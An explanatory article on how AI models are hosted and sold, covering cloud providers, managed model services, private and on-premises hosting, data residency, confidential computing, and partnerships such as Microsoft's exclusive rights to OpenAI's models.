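# Cloud concentration, lock-in and private hosting of AI models

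## The companies and systems involved in running an AI model

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a very long list of numbers and software that uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. Running one takes specialised chips, and few organisations own enough of them. Most rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing, storage and software services from its own data centres. The three largest, which the industry calls hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They take about two-thirds of cloud revenue, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology.

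A law firm, hospital or ministry that uses a model this way sends its text through machines and software owned by several other companies. Some of those companies may be able to read the text, and some can switch the service off. Many organisations therefore ask for private hosting, where the model runs in an environment reserved for one customer. How much control this gives them depends on which company does which job. Tracing a single request makes those jobs easier to tell apart.

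### One request, from a lawyer's screen to a chip and back

Harvey is an application firm, meaning it builds a product on models that other companies trained. Its product is a research and document tool for lawyers. When a lawyer uploads a supply contract and asks which clauses let the supplier raise its prices, Harvey's software combines the question, the text of the contract and Harvey's instructions into one text, called the prompt.

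Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs*, written for customers in May 2025, describes how a prompt reaches the models that Harvey rents through AWS and Google. Harvey's software sends the encrypted prompt to an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program can request work from another over a network. The request arrives at an endpoint, a network address inside the AWS or Google environment. The endpoint checks that the request comes from Harvey and forwards it to a model instance, which is one running copy of the model. The instance produces an answer, the endpoint returns it, and Harvey's software displays it to the lawyer.

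On the AWS route, the endpoint belongs to Amazon Bedrock, a managed model service, which is a cloud provider's service that runs many developers' models for its customers. If the model is Claude, Anthropic is the model developer because it trained the model, but it does not run this copy. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS keeps a separate internal account for each developer in each region and copies the developer's software into it. AWS staff own and operate these accounts. Developers cannot access them, so they cannot access the prompts, answers or logs.

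The law firm thus operates the lawyer's computer, Harvey operates the application, and AWS operates everything from the endpoint to the chip. Harvey's *Subprocessor List* of April 2026 also names Anthropic as a direct supplier of the model, with processing only in the United States, and says that customers who have chosen another location can get Claude through AWS or Google instead. Different companies can therefore handle the same question to the same model, depending on a location setting that the lawyers asking it may never have seen.

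### Weights, inference and the control plane

A model's weights are the numbers that make it up. Training sets them, at great expense. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. For example, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes, and operators of such models spread the weights over several chips working in parallel. Ergo's software uses only about 55 billion of the weights at each step, choosing eight of 256 blocks and adding one that always runs. This saves computation, but all the weights must stay readily accessible because the next step may need different blocks.

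Anyone who has a usable copy of the weights file and the necessary chips can run the model without asking its developer. Most questions about private hosting stem from this. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access through an API or a finished product, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. Ergo is an open-weight model that customers can use through Bedrock or download and run on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

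*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) cites a formal definition of "open" under which anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without permission. Many firms that advertise openness grant only some of these freedoms, and with conditions, which critics call "open washing". The criticism is fair if the aim is to check how a company built its model, because that requires the training data and code as well as the weights. But a customer needs only the weights and a licence to run them commercially to host the model wherever it likes.

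The control plane, the software that manages the service, matters as much as the weights. It controls who may log in, what they may do, which settings apply, and when the service updates or stops. It is separate from the part that carries prompts and answers. Bedrock's retention settings, described in AWS's *Data retention*, show how much an operator can decide through the control plane. A customer's administrator uses it to set whether AWS may store prompts and answers and whether AWS staff may review them, but each model has a minimum requirement. Anthropic requires human review for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and may examine it, without passing it to Anthropic. If the administrator has chosen zero data retention, which means nothing is kept after the answer is returned, Bedrock refuses every request to those two models.

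Anthropic cannot see customers' prompts on Bedrock, but it sets a condition that AWS enforces on customers, and it decides which accounts are exempt. In May 2025, Harvey promised in its FAQs that its cloud suppliers would neither store nor review customers' data. Harvey could not keep that promise for Fable 5 without an exemption.

### The layers and the companies in them

The industry describes these companies and systems as a stack of layers, each depending on the one below. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), uses four layers: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. The table splits data centres from the services that run in them, because private hosting often separates the two.

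| Layer | What it supplies | Specialist companies | The hyperscalers' own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and inference | Nvidia and AMD (design), TSMC (manufacture) | Trainium (Amazon), TPU (Google), Maia (Microsoft) |
| Data centres | Buildings, power, cooling, networks | CoreWeave | All three |
| Cloud services | Rented computing, storage, managed model services | CoreWeave | Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, Google Vertex AI |
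| Models | Trained weights, or access to them | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral | Ergo (Amazon), Gemini (Google), Microsoft's own models |
| Applications | Products for end customers | Harvey, Legora | Office (Microsoft), Search (Google), online retail (Amazon) |

A hyperscaler rents out infrastructure, resells other companies' models and builds its own. AWS, for example, buys Nvidia's chips on a huge scale. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Matt Garman, claimed the world's largest fleet of them and announced two million more over two years. AWS also rents out Amazon's own Trainium chips, which compete with Nvidia's. It resells Claude, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. Since April 2026 it has also resold OpenAI's models, which became available one day after OpenAI and Microsoft revised a partnership that had kept most of OpenAI's services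 on Azure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Ergo is now in the same catalogue.

A cloud provider can resell a model without raising its price. Amazon charges the same for OpenAI's models as OpenAI does, and the spending counts toward any amount the customer has already committed to spend with AWS (Amazon, 2026). For a company that still has to meet such a commitment, buying the same model through its cloud provider is the obvious choice.

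The layers also constrain one another. Software written for one maker's chips may not run on another's. The FTC's staff give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which works only with Nvidia chips. They also found, from evidence collected up to September 2024, that customers could rent the hyperscalers' own chips but not buy them. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon, one of the three hyperscalers, plans to sell its Trainium3 chip to outside customers in 2027. A model tuned for that chip would then no longer have to run in Amazon's cloud.

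### Where the machine stands, who operates it, and whose law reaches the operator

Sellers of private hosting tend to say that data "stays" in Europe, in the country or in the building. That describes only the data's location, but buyers often also infer from it who operates the machine and which governments can give that operator orders.

On 2 December 2026 Amazon began offering Claude on-premises, on machines that AWS runs in the customer's own data centre. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer supplies the space and power, AWS installs and operates the machines, and the customer's programs reach Claude through the same Bedrock API as in the public cloud. Prompts and answers stay inside the customer's security perimeter during inference, and Amazon describes a design in which its own staff have no access to them.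 The weights must also be in the building, since inference happens there, but the customer does not hold a copy it could run by itself. A company that downloads Ergo onto its own servers also has the machines on its premises, but it operates them itself and can keep running the model if its relations with Amazon break down.

The legal entity behind a supplier can be in a different country from the data. Legora, another maker of legal software, lists both locations in its *Pre-approved Sub-processors*. Microsoft's entity is Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited in Dublin, both for European customers, whose data Microsoft processes in Europe, and for American customers, whose data is in the United States. Storage and inference can also happen in different places. Legora's Asia-Pacific customers have their files in Australia, but the AWS and Microsoft models that work on those files may run in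 Europe or elsewhere in Asia-Pacific.

The Dublin company and AWS's entity on the same list, a Luxembourg company, both have American parents. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control when they receive a valid order, wherever the data is stored. Irish, Luxembourg and EU law also bind the subsidiaries, so an operator can face conflicting orders. How much data a disclosure order would yield depends on the settings described earlier. It would yield almost nothing if the operator stores no prompts and cannot read them as they pass through, and up to a month of text if the model requires retention.

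Customers outside the United States increasingly ask for a "sovereign cloud" to reduce their reliance on American companies, but a service sold under that label can still belong to one. For example, AWS sells a region called the European Sovereign Cloud. Its machines are in Europe, but Amazon, an American company, still owns AWS.

### Concentration, lock-in and dependence

Complaints about the cloud industry tend to conflate concentration, lock-in and dependence. A market is concentrated when a few suppliers make most of the sales. A customer is locked in when it stays with a supplier because leaving would cost more than a better offer would save. A customer is dependent when it has no workable substitute at any price it could pay.

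A customer can be locked in to a vendor even when the market is not concentrated and other vendors would serve it equally well. In an invented example, a law firm pays $100,000 a year for a document tool. Twenty other vendors of similar size sell tools that would do the job equally well, and the best offer is $80,000 a year. But the firm has years of annotations in its current vendor's private format, and recreating them elsewhere would cost $90,000. The cheaper tool would save only $60,000 over a three-year contract, so the firm stays. Over five years it would save $100,000, and the firm would move. Lock-in therefore depends on how far ahead a customer plans as well as on the cost of leaving.

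The other conditions can also occur alone. If only two clouds sold a certain open-weight model, but both used the same API and customers stored nothing on either, the market would be highly concentrated, yet a customer could still change supplier in an afternoon. If dozens of models were on sale but only one handled contracts in Georgian well enough for a firm in Tbilisi, that firm could cancel at any time, free of charge, but would have no adequate replacement. Paying a customer's moving costs would remedy lock-in, but it would not help this firm because it has no other suitable model to move to.

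Whether a substitute is workable depends on the task. Amazon (2026) compared open-weight and closed models when it released Ergo. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Ergo scored 74.2, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Ergo scored 21.3, against 61.2 for Opus 5.5 and 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. These are mostly Amazon's own measurements of its own product, but biased testing is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points. A software company might notice little difference if it replaced a closed model with Ergo, but a research laboratory would lose most of the capability it was paying for.

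The conditions can also hold at one layer and fail at another. GeekWire quotes Garman on customers in the years when AWS could not offer OpenAI's models: "Their production applications run in AWS. Their data is in AWS." He said those who wanted the models had to go elsewhere. They could add a second supplier for the model far more easily than they could move everything else. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight models to each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, and customers to use several to avoid lock-in to one. Jassy has a service to sell, but the forecast is plausible for routine work. A customer that reaches all eight models through Bedrock can easily drop any one of them, while its logins, permissions, logs and spending commitments remain with AWS.

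## Hosting arrangements, from public service to the customer's own servers

Sellers of AI models use the word "private" to mean very different things. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a private cloud as infrastructure "provisioned for exclusive use by a single organization". Under this definition, anyone may own or operate the machines, and they may be in the customer's building or elsewhere, such as an outside company's data centre.

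Amazon Bedrock does not meet the definition because its customers share the service, but AWS calls parts of it private. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, a customer who tunes a model on its own data gets a "private copy" that no other customer can use. AWS also offers private connections to the shared service through PrivateLink, which gives Bedrock an address inside the customer's own section of AWS's network, so prompts do not have to cross the public internet. AWS (2026) extended PrivateLink to a second Bedrock endpoint in February 2026.

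PrivateLink also works with a service in which Anthropic, rather than AWS, processes the prompts, so a buyer who knows only that the connection is private can't tell who can read the prompts once they arrive. It is more useful to ask who holds the weights, who can read prompts, who controls updates and who can stop the service. The answers differ across six arrangements.

### Services that many customers share

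In the simplest arrangement, a company sends prompts to a developer's own API, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and the developer runs the model. The developer holds the weights, decides when to retire a version and can close the customer's account. It can also read prompts, as far as its retention terms allow. The developer often relies on a cloud provider itself. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude partly on Amazon's Trainium chips and calls AWS its primary cloud provider.

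In a managed model service, the cloud provider runs the model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI does not receive the prompts, but authorised Microsoft employees may read text that Microsoft's abuse monitoring has flagged. Google runs Claude in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google also sets the retirement dates for old versions, which can differ from Anthropic's. A hospital that has spent months testing one version may care more about its retirement date than about the privacy terms.

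The third arrangement is a developer-run platform bought through a cloud account. Claude Platform on AWS, on general sale since 11 May 2026, is the clearest example. Customers log in with their AWS credentials and pay through their AWS bill, and the spending counts toward their AWS commitment. But Anthropic operates the service and, as AWS (2026) stated at launch, processes the data outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* warns that inference may run in Anthropic's primary cloud and that parts of the service may move without notice. AWS leaves the platform out of its standard compliance certifications and audit reports, so customers that rely on those must do their own checks. Customers typically get new features on the day Anthropic releases them.

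The same cloud catalogue can include models run by the cloud provider and models run by their developer. In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models and Anthropic runs Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", and Anthropic runs Claude in both. A buyer could easily take the first label to mean that Microsoft runs the model. Google Cloud labels its two Claude services "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed", which are much harder to misread.

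### How Bedrock keeps the developer out

Bedrock's separation depends on model deployment accounts, which are internal accounts that AWS keeps for each developer. People and programs in one AWS account cannot reach anything in another unless someone with authority over that second account grants permission.

The developer first gives AWS the model and the software for running and tuning it. An answer in AWS re:Post's *is there any documentation on how aws bedrock can be hipaa eligible* quotes older AWS documentation, which says developers uploaded their models to an "escrow account". Bedrock could call the models there, but the escrow account had no permission to access Bedrock's accounts.

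AWS then makes what it calls a deep copy in the deployment account. In programming, a deep copy duplicates the contents instead of pointing back to the original. Such a copy can run without contacting the developer, and it does not change when the developer changes its own version. Bedrock runs inference on each prompt inside the account. The developer sees none of this, because AWS owns the account and gives the developer no permissions there.

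This design makes Claude easier to sell to customers such as a bank that has already vetted AWS, because the bank can use Claude without adding Anthropic to the list of companies that process its data. Anthropic refers customers to Bedrock if they need AWS as their sole data processor. However, Anthropic cannot itself install anything in the account, so its features reach Bedrock later, on AWS's schedule, and some, such as running code in Anthropic's sandbox, are unavailable there.

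The developer also has to trust AWS with its most valuable asset, the model weights, because AWS now holds a working copy. Poolside, which develops coding models, says that for extra protection its models are encrypted with keys that the customer manages and stored in a deployment account that Poolside cannot enter.

The deployment account prevents Anthropic from taking customers' prompts, but AWS can still send them to Anthropic if its policy and contracts allow it. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to let prompts and answers go to Anthropic for 30 days. Within months, AWS replaced this requirement with review by its own staff.

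### Data residency and control

Data residency refers to where a supplier stores and processes data, while control refers to who can read the data, change the model or switch it off.

A German company that signs up for Claude Platform on AWS can choose Frankfurt as its region. That choice determines which gateway receives its requests and where AWS keeps the access and billing records, but not where the model runs. Anthropic lists two geographic settings for inference, the United States and worldwide, so the company has no setting that keeps inference in Europe.

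The cloud providers' own services offer more choice of location, with some limits. On Bedrock, a customer can restrict many Claude models to a single region or a group of European regions. Anthropic notes that single-region endpoints on Google's managed service serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, so a customer who wants to run a newer one in Europe has to accept any EU region Google chooses. With a "Global" deployment of an OpenAI model, Microsoft keeps stored data in the geography the customer picked but may process prompts anywhere it has deployed the model.

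Residency also costs extra. Single-region endpoints on Bedrock, regional and multi-region endpoints on Google's service, and the US-only setting on Claude Platform on AWS are all 10 percent more expensive than the worldwide option. Paying more does not change who operates the service. InfoQ (2026) makes this point about Claude in Foundry: Anthropic runs inference under either hosting option, and as an American company it is subject to the CLOUD Act.

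A company can also have control without residency. A Danish firm that runs an open-weight model on rented servers in Singapore sends its data outside Europe, but it alone decides which version runs and what the software records.

### Capacity, networks and machines reserved for one customer

The fourth arrangement is dedicated capacity in the customer's virtual private cloud (VPC), a section of the provider's network that software isolates from other customers. The physical machines may still serve several customers, so a VPC is not necessarily a private cloud as NIST defines it.

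Sellers offer parts of this arrangement separately. Google Cloud sells "Provisioned Throughput", which reserves capacity for one customer at a fixed cost. This protects the customer from slow answers at busy times, but Google still runs the model. PrivateLink protects the route to the model. A customer that wants its own model instance has to run it on machines in its own cloud account. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, supplies its models for this purpose as containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. The customer rents the chips and starts the container, and its prompts need not go to Cohere. The customer can also keep a tested version for as long as its licence lasts. The cloud provider still owns the machines and can suspend the account.

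The fifth arrangement puts a proprietary model on the customer's premises, but who operates it varies. AWS installs and runs the machines in its new on-premises offer for Claude. Since August 2025, Google has sold Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud for customers' own data centres. Cohere and the French developer Mistral license models that the customer's staff install and run on the customer's own servers. Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models.

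Some on-premises systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to the supplier. Google sells an air-gapped edition of Distributed Cloud, mainly for governments and the military. The supplier of an air-gapped system cannot read prompts remotely, push an update or send a shutdown command. Its only remaining means of control are to write an expiry date into the licence, refuse to deliver the next version or go to court. But someone also has to bring in security fixes physically, so the customer may run a model with a known fault for months.

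The last arrangement is a self-hosted open-weight model. The customer downloads the weights, chooses the software that runs them and is responsible for everything that goes wrong. The hardware can be a serious obstacle. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1.128 terabytes of chip memory, so Ergo's 1.1 terabytes of weights would leave only 28 gigabytes for the working data of every conversation in progress. The customer would need a larger server, a second one, or a compressed version of the model.

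Companies can use open-weight models without hosting the models themselves. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced a managed service for DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and four other models, all from Chinese developers. A company can use DeepSeek's model through this service without sending prompts to DeepSeek, but AWS runs the model. If AWS drops it, the customer can download the same weights and run them elsewhere, which no customer can do with Claude.

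| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read prompts | Who controls updates | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer, within its retention terms | Developer | Developer |
| Managed model service | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, where its terms or the model's terms allow | Cloud provider, using versions the developer supplies | Cloud provider |
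| Developer-run platform bought through a cloud account | Developer | Developer, within its retention terms | Developer | Developer; cloud provider, by blocking logins |
| Dedicated instance in the customer's cloud network | Customer's cloud account, under licence | Customer; cloud provider, unless technical barriers prevent it | Customer, among the versions on offer | Customer; cloud provider |
| Proprietary model on-premises | A copy is on site, often sealed against the customer | Customer; supplier, if it operates the machines and has access | Supplier if connected; customer if air-gapped | Customer; supplier if connected |
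| Self-hosted open-weight model | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer; the landlord, if the machines are rented |

The table shows technical power. Contracts narrow it, and a government can order any of these companies to use it.

### Confidential computing

Suppliers have long encrypted data in storage and on the network. But a processor normally needs readable data, so anyone who controls the machine could copy prompts from its memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. For large models, the AI chips also need this protection, which Nvidia introduced with its Hopper generation.

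Encrypted memory is of little use if the protected program itself leaks the data. The customer therefore needs to know which program is running, and it finds out through attestation, a signed report from the hardware. Suppose a hospital will release the key to its patient records only to a machine running approved software:

1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads. Changing one character of the software changes the measurement.
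2. The hospital's key server sends the machine a fresh random number, so that the machine cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and a public key belonging to the protected program. It signs with a secret key that traces back to the chip's maker.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved software.
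5. If both are right, the server encrypts the records' key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the protected program can open it.

AWS applies some of these ideas in Mantle, the software that runs inference for Bedrock. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that all Bedrock models now run on Mantle. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, engineers left out every tool that would let an operator log in to the machines, and the system accepts only signed software. A security module produces signed measurements for the services that handle weights and prompts. This design is a stronger safeguard than a rule telling staff not to look. But AWS describes no step in which the customer's own software checks a measurement before it sends a prompt, as the hospital's server does above, so the customer largely has to trust AWS that the check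 happens.

Attestation also shows only which software is running, and approved software can store prompts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes Bedrock's zero operator access as "subject to" exceptions for particular models. Under one exception, which covers the Claude Fable models, AWS staff may read stored traffic that an automated filter has flagged. This can be consistent with zero operator access, because the staff read a stored copy and never log in to the inference machine. But a customer who has read only the description of Mantle would not expect it.

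Someone therefore has to inspect the approved software and judge whether it is harmless. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker, whose keys authenticate every report, and whoever guards the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract Intel attestation keys, which let an attacker forge reports that pass verification. The attack needs physical access, so in a hyperscaler's data centre the threat comes mainly from insiders.

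On-premises hosting reverses the problem, because the developer wants to keep its weights secret from the customer, who owns the building and can open the server at any time. The developer can deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only after attestation. Physical attacks are a much greater worry here, so developers have good reason to be slow to send their best models to customers' sites.

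### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It is a hard case for defining "private" hosting because it protects users from the operator unusually well but gives them almost no control. Millions of people share the service, and Apple designed both the servers and the software.

Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the servers' attested measurements against a public log of software Apple has released. It then encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can open it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard to steer one person's requests to a compromised machine. The servers have no remote login for administrators, and their software deletes the request after sending the answer. Apple also publishes the software images so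 that outside researchers can look for flaws.

Apple's system goes further than Mantle because the user's device will not send data to software that is missing from the public log. To install a version that copied requests, Apple would have to publish it where researchers could find it. Researchers would still have to notice the change, and users would still depend on Apple's chips and on the phone software that performs the check.

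Yet the user cannot choose the model, postpone an update or keep the service running if Apple ends it. Because Apple reserves nothing for a single customer, Private Cloud Compute is neither a private cloud by the NIST definition nor private hosting. A company that runs an open-weight model on an ordinary server in its basement has full control, but any administrator with the right password can read what employees type. A law firm worried about exposing its clients' secrets might sensibly prefer Apple's design, while a hospital that must not lose a tested model would do better with its own server.

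### Which models are available where

The hosting arrangement limits which models a customer can use, as with Anthropic's strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

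Customers can get Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic. Claude Platform on AWS receives new models at the same time as Anthropic's own API. Bedrock also offers Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* notes that the model works through only one of Bedrock's two endpoints. Microsoft (2026) lists Fable 5.2 in Foundry as hosted on Anthropic's infrastructure. Foundry customers who require hosting on Azure can use only Opus 5.5 or a smaller model. Google's managed service offers Claude models up to at least Fable 5.1.

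Mythos 5.2 is harder to get. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced it on 30 November for verified security teams in AWS GovCloud, a group of AWS regions for US government work. GovCloud is what NIST calls a community cloud because many agencies and contractors share it.

OpenAI sells its GPT models through its own API, and Microsoft and AWS run them as managed services. OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models, such as gpt-oss-120b, but not those of its leading ones. Google offers Gemini through its own cloud and on customers' premises through Distributed Cloud. Air-gapped Distributed Cloud sites run the version last delivered to them.

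A customer that wants to hold usable weights itself can choose an open-weight model such as Ergo, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM or Qwen, or license a model from a developer such as Cohere or Mistral. Judging by Amazon's tests of Ergo, the customer may lose little performance on software work but a great deal on scientific work. Amazon's on-premises Claude is aimed at customers who will not accept that loss and cannot send their data off-site.

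## Partnerships that decide where models and data run

Until April 2026, a company with its data on AWS could not use OpenAI's leading models there, because OpenAI had agreed to offer its API only on Microsoft's cloud. The agreement was part of a partnership in which Microsoft supplied money and computing capacity on a scale few others could match. Deals like this determine which models customers can use in each cloud. Cloud providers also make deals with application firms, and those can determine where a business's data goes even if the business never chose a cloud itself.

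### What the FTC's staff found

The most detailed evidence about these contracts comes from the FTC. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025. Staff had read internal documents but had to protect trade secrets, so many of their findings concern "at least one" partnership without naming it. They also warned that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis.

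By then, according to press reports the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The investors received equity or rights to profits, although Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights. The press also reported that all three deals included revenue sharing that extended to sales through the developer's own API, so the cloud provider would earn money even from customers who don't use its cloud.

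Some of the providers had influence without votes. At least one partnership entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Two kinds of contract term affect customers more directly. An exclusivity term keeps a developer's models, or some of its business, off other clouds. A parity term requires the developer to treat its partner's cloud as well as its own service or other clouds. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers. One provider also sought equal features, prices and marketing, and equal pay for the salespeople who sold the model. A bank that buys only through AWS would benefit from a parity term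 between AWS and a developer, but would lose access to a model whose developer had promised exclusivity to Microsoft.

The partnerships also gave cloud providers information. At least one provider could see customer counts for its partner's own API and weekly revenue trends. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Providers use such forecasts to decide where to build data centres and which chips to install. Those decisions later limit the regions a customer can choose. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Providers can also see how much customers use each model in their managed services, including models from developers they have not partnered with.

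As part of the exchange, Anthropic also works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on future generations of Trainium. The staff found that at least one provider wanted its partnership to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Co-design can affect where a model runs even when the contract doesn't require exclusivity. If a model runs most cheaply on Trainium, and Amazon keeps nearly all Trainium chips in its own data centres, the developer has a good reason to run the model in those data centres.

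### How circular spending works

The FTC's staff call it "circular spending" when a deal requires a developer to spend much of a cloud provider's investment on that provider's services. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, equal to Amazon's investment at that stage. Anthropic also reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google's investment.

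An invented example shows why a provider might like such a deal:

1. A cloud provider pays $1 billion for 10 percent of a developer.
2. The developer promises to buy $800 million of the provider's cloud services over four years. It has $200 million left for salaries and everything else.
3. Supplying those services costs the provider $480 million, so it makes $320 million on them.
4. After four years, the provider has spent $680 million net on a stake that would have cost any other investor $1 billion.

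The saving is smaller if the developer would have been a customer anyway. If it would have bought $500 million of services from the same provider without the deal, for example, the provider would have made $200 million on them. The deal then adds only $120 million, and the stake effectively costs $880 million. Discounts reduce the saving further, and FTC staff found that some partners received discounts much larger than certain ones the providers advertised.

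The provider also risks less than an ordinary investor. If the developer in the example fails after two years, having spent $400 million, the provider has already made $160 million on its services and still owns the servers. One provider argued in its internal papers that it could rent the capacity to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

The provider in the example reports $200 million of additional cloud revenue a year, even though the cash came from its own investment. The revenue is real, because the developer uses the machines to train models and serve paying users, but a shareholder could mistake it for demand from independent customers. This concern is strongest when the developer has little other income.

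Accounts differ on whether the investment depends on the cloud contract. One company said publicly that separate teams negotiated the two, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies viewed them as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. The link seems to have been explicit in Amazon's later deal with OpenAI. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, citing GeekWire's reading of securities filings, reports that $35 billion of the investment would have lapsed if the companies' collaboration agreement had ended. This account is second-hand and the filings were partly redacted, but it fits what FTC staff saw in the earlier partnerships.

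### How Microsoft lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models

OpenAI announced in July 2019 that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft then built a supercomputer only for OpenAI. When the companies extended the partnership in January 2023, Microsoft said that Azure would run all of OpenAI's work, from research to products and the API. A business could buy access to OpenAI's models from either company, but its prompts went to Azure either way.

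As OpenAI's need for computing capacity grew, Microsoft gave up its rights in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would replace its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply the capacity before turning to anyone else. Microsoft also let OpenAI build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training.

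A new agreement in October 2025 removed the right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft (2025) put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI could now run products such as ChatGPT on any cloud, but its API stayed exclusive to Azure until an expert panel verified a claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most human work. A firm that built OpenAI's models into its own software through the API was therefore still sending its customers' text to Azure, although an employee typing into ChatGPT might be using any cloud.

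The October agreement made an exception for US national security customers, who could use the API on any cloud. These agencies work in specially approved environments and are unlikely to move secret data to suit a supplier's contract, so they were probably powerful enough to change the terms. The agreement also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, so a contract with a cloud provider affected whether customers could run OpenAI's models without one.

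Amazon's February 2026 deal with OpenAI tested Microsoft's remaining exclusivity. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" with Amazon that would run on Bedrock. The word "stateful" mattered because Microsoft's exclusive right covered stateless APIs. With a stateless API, each request has to include everything the model needs to answer it, although the operator may still keep logs. A stateful service stores earlier steps, files and permissions, so a software agent can work on a task for days. Such a service is useful to customers, and Amazon could also host it without breaking OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

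On the same day, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that any stateless call to OpenAI's models would run on Azure, even if it came from a collaboration with Amazon. Microsoft, Amazon's main competitor, could therefore have processed the text of a customer dealing with Amazon. The choice of seller would also decide where customers' data went when they used Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents. Customers who bought it from Amazon would use Bedrock, and those who bought it from OpenAI would use Azure, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*.

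The exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says the amended agreement lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

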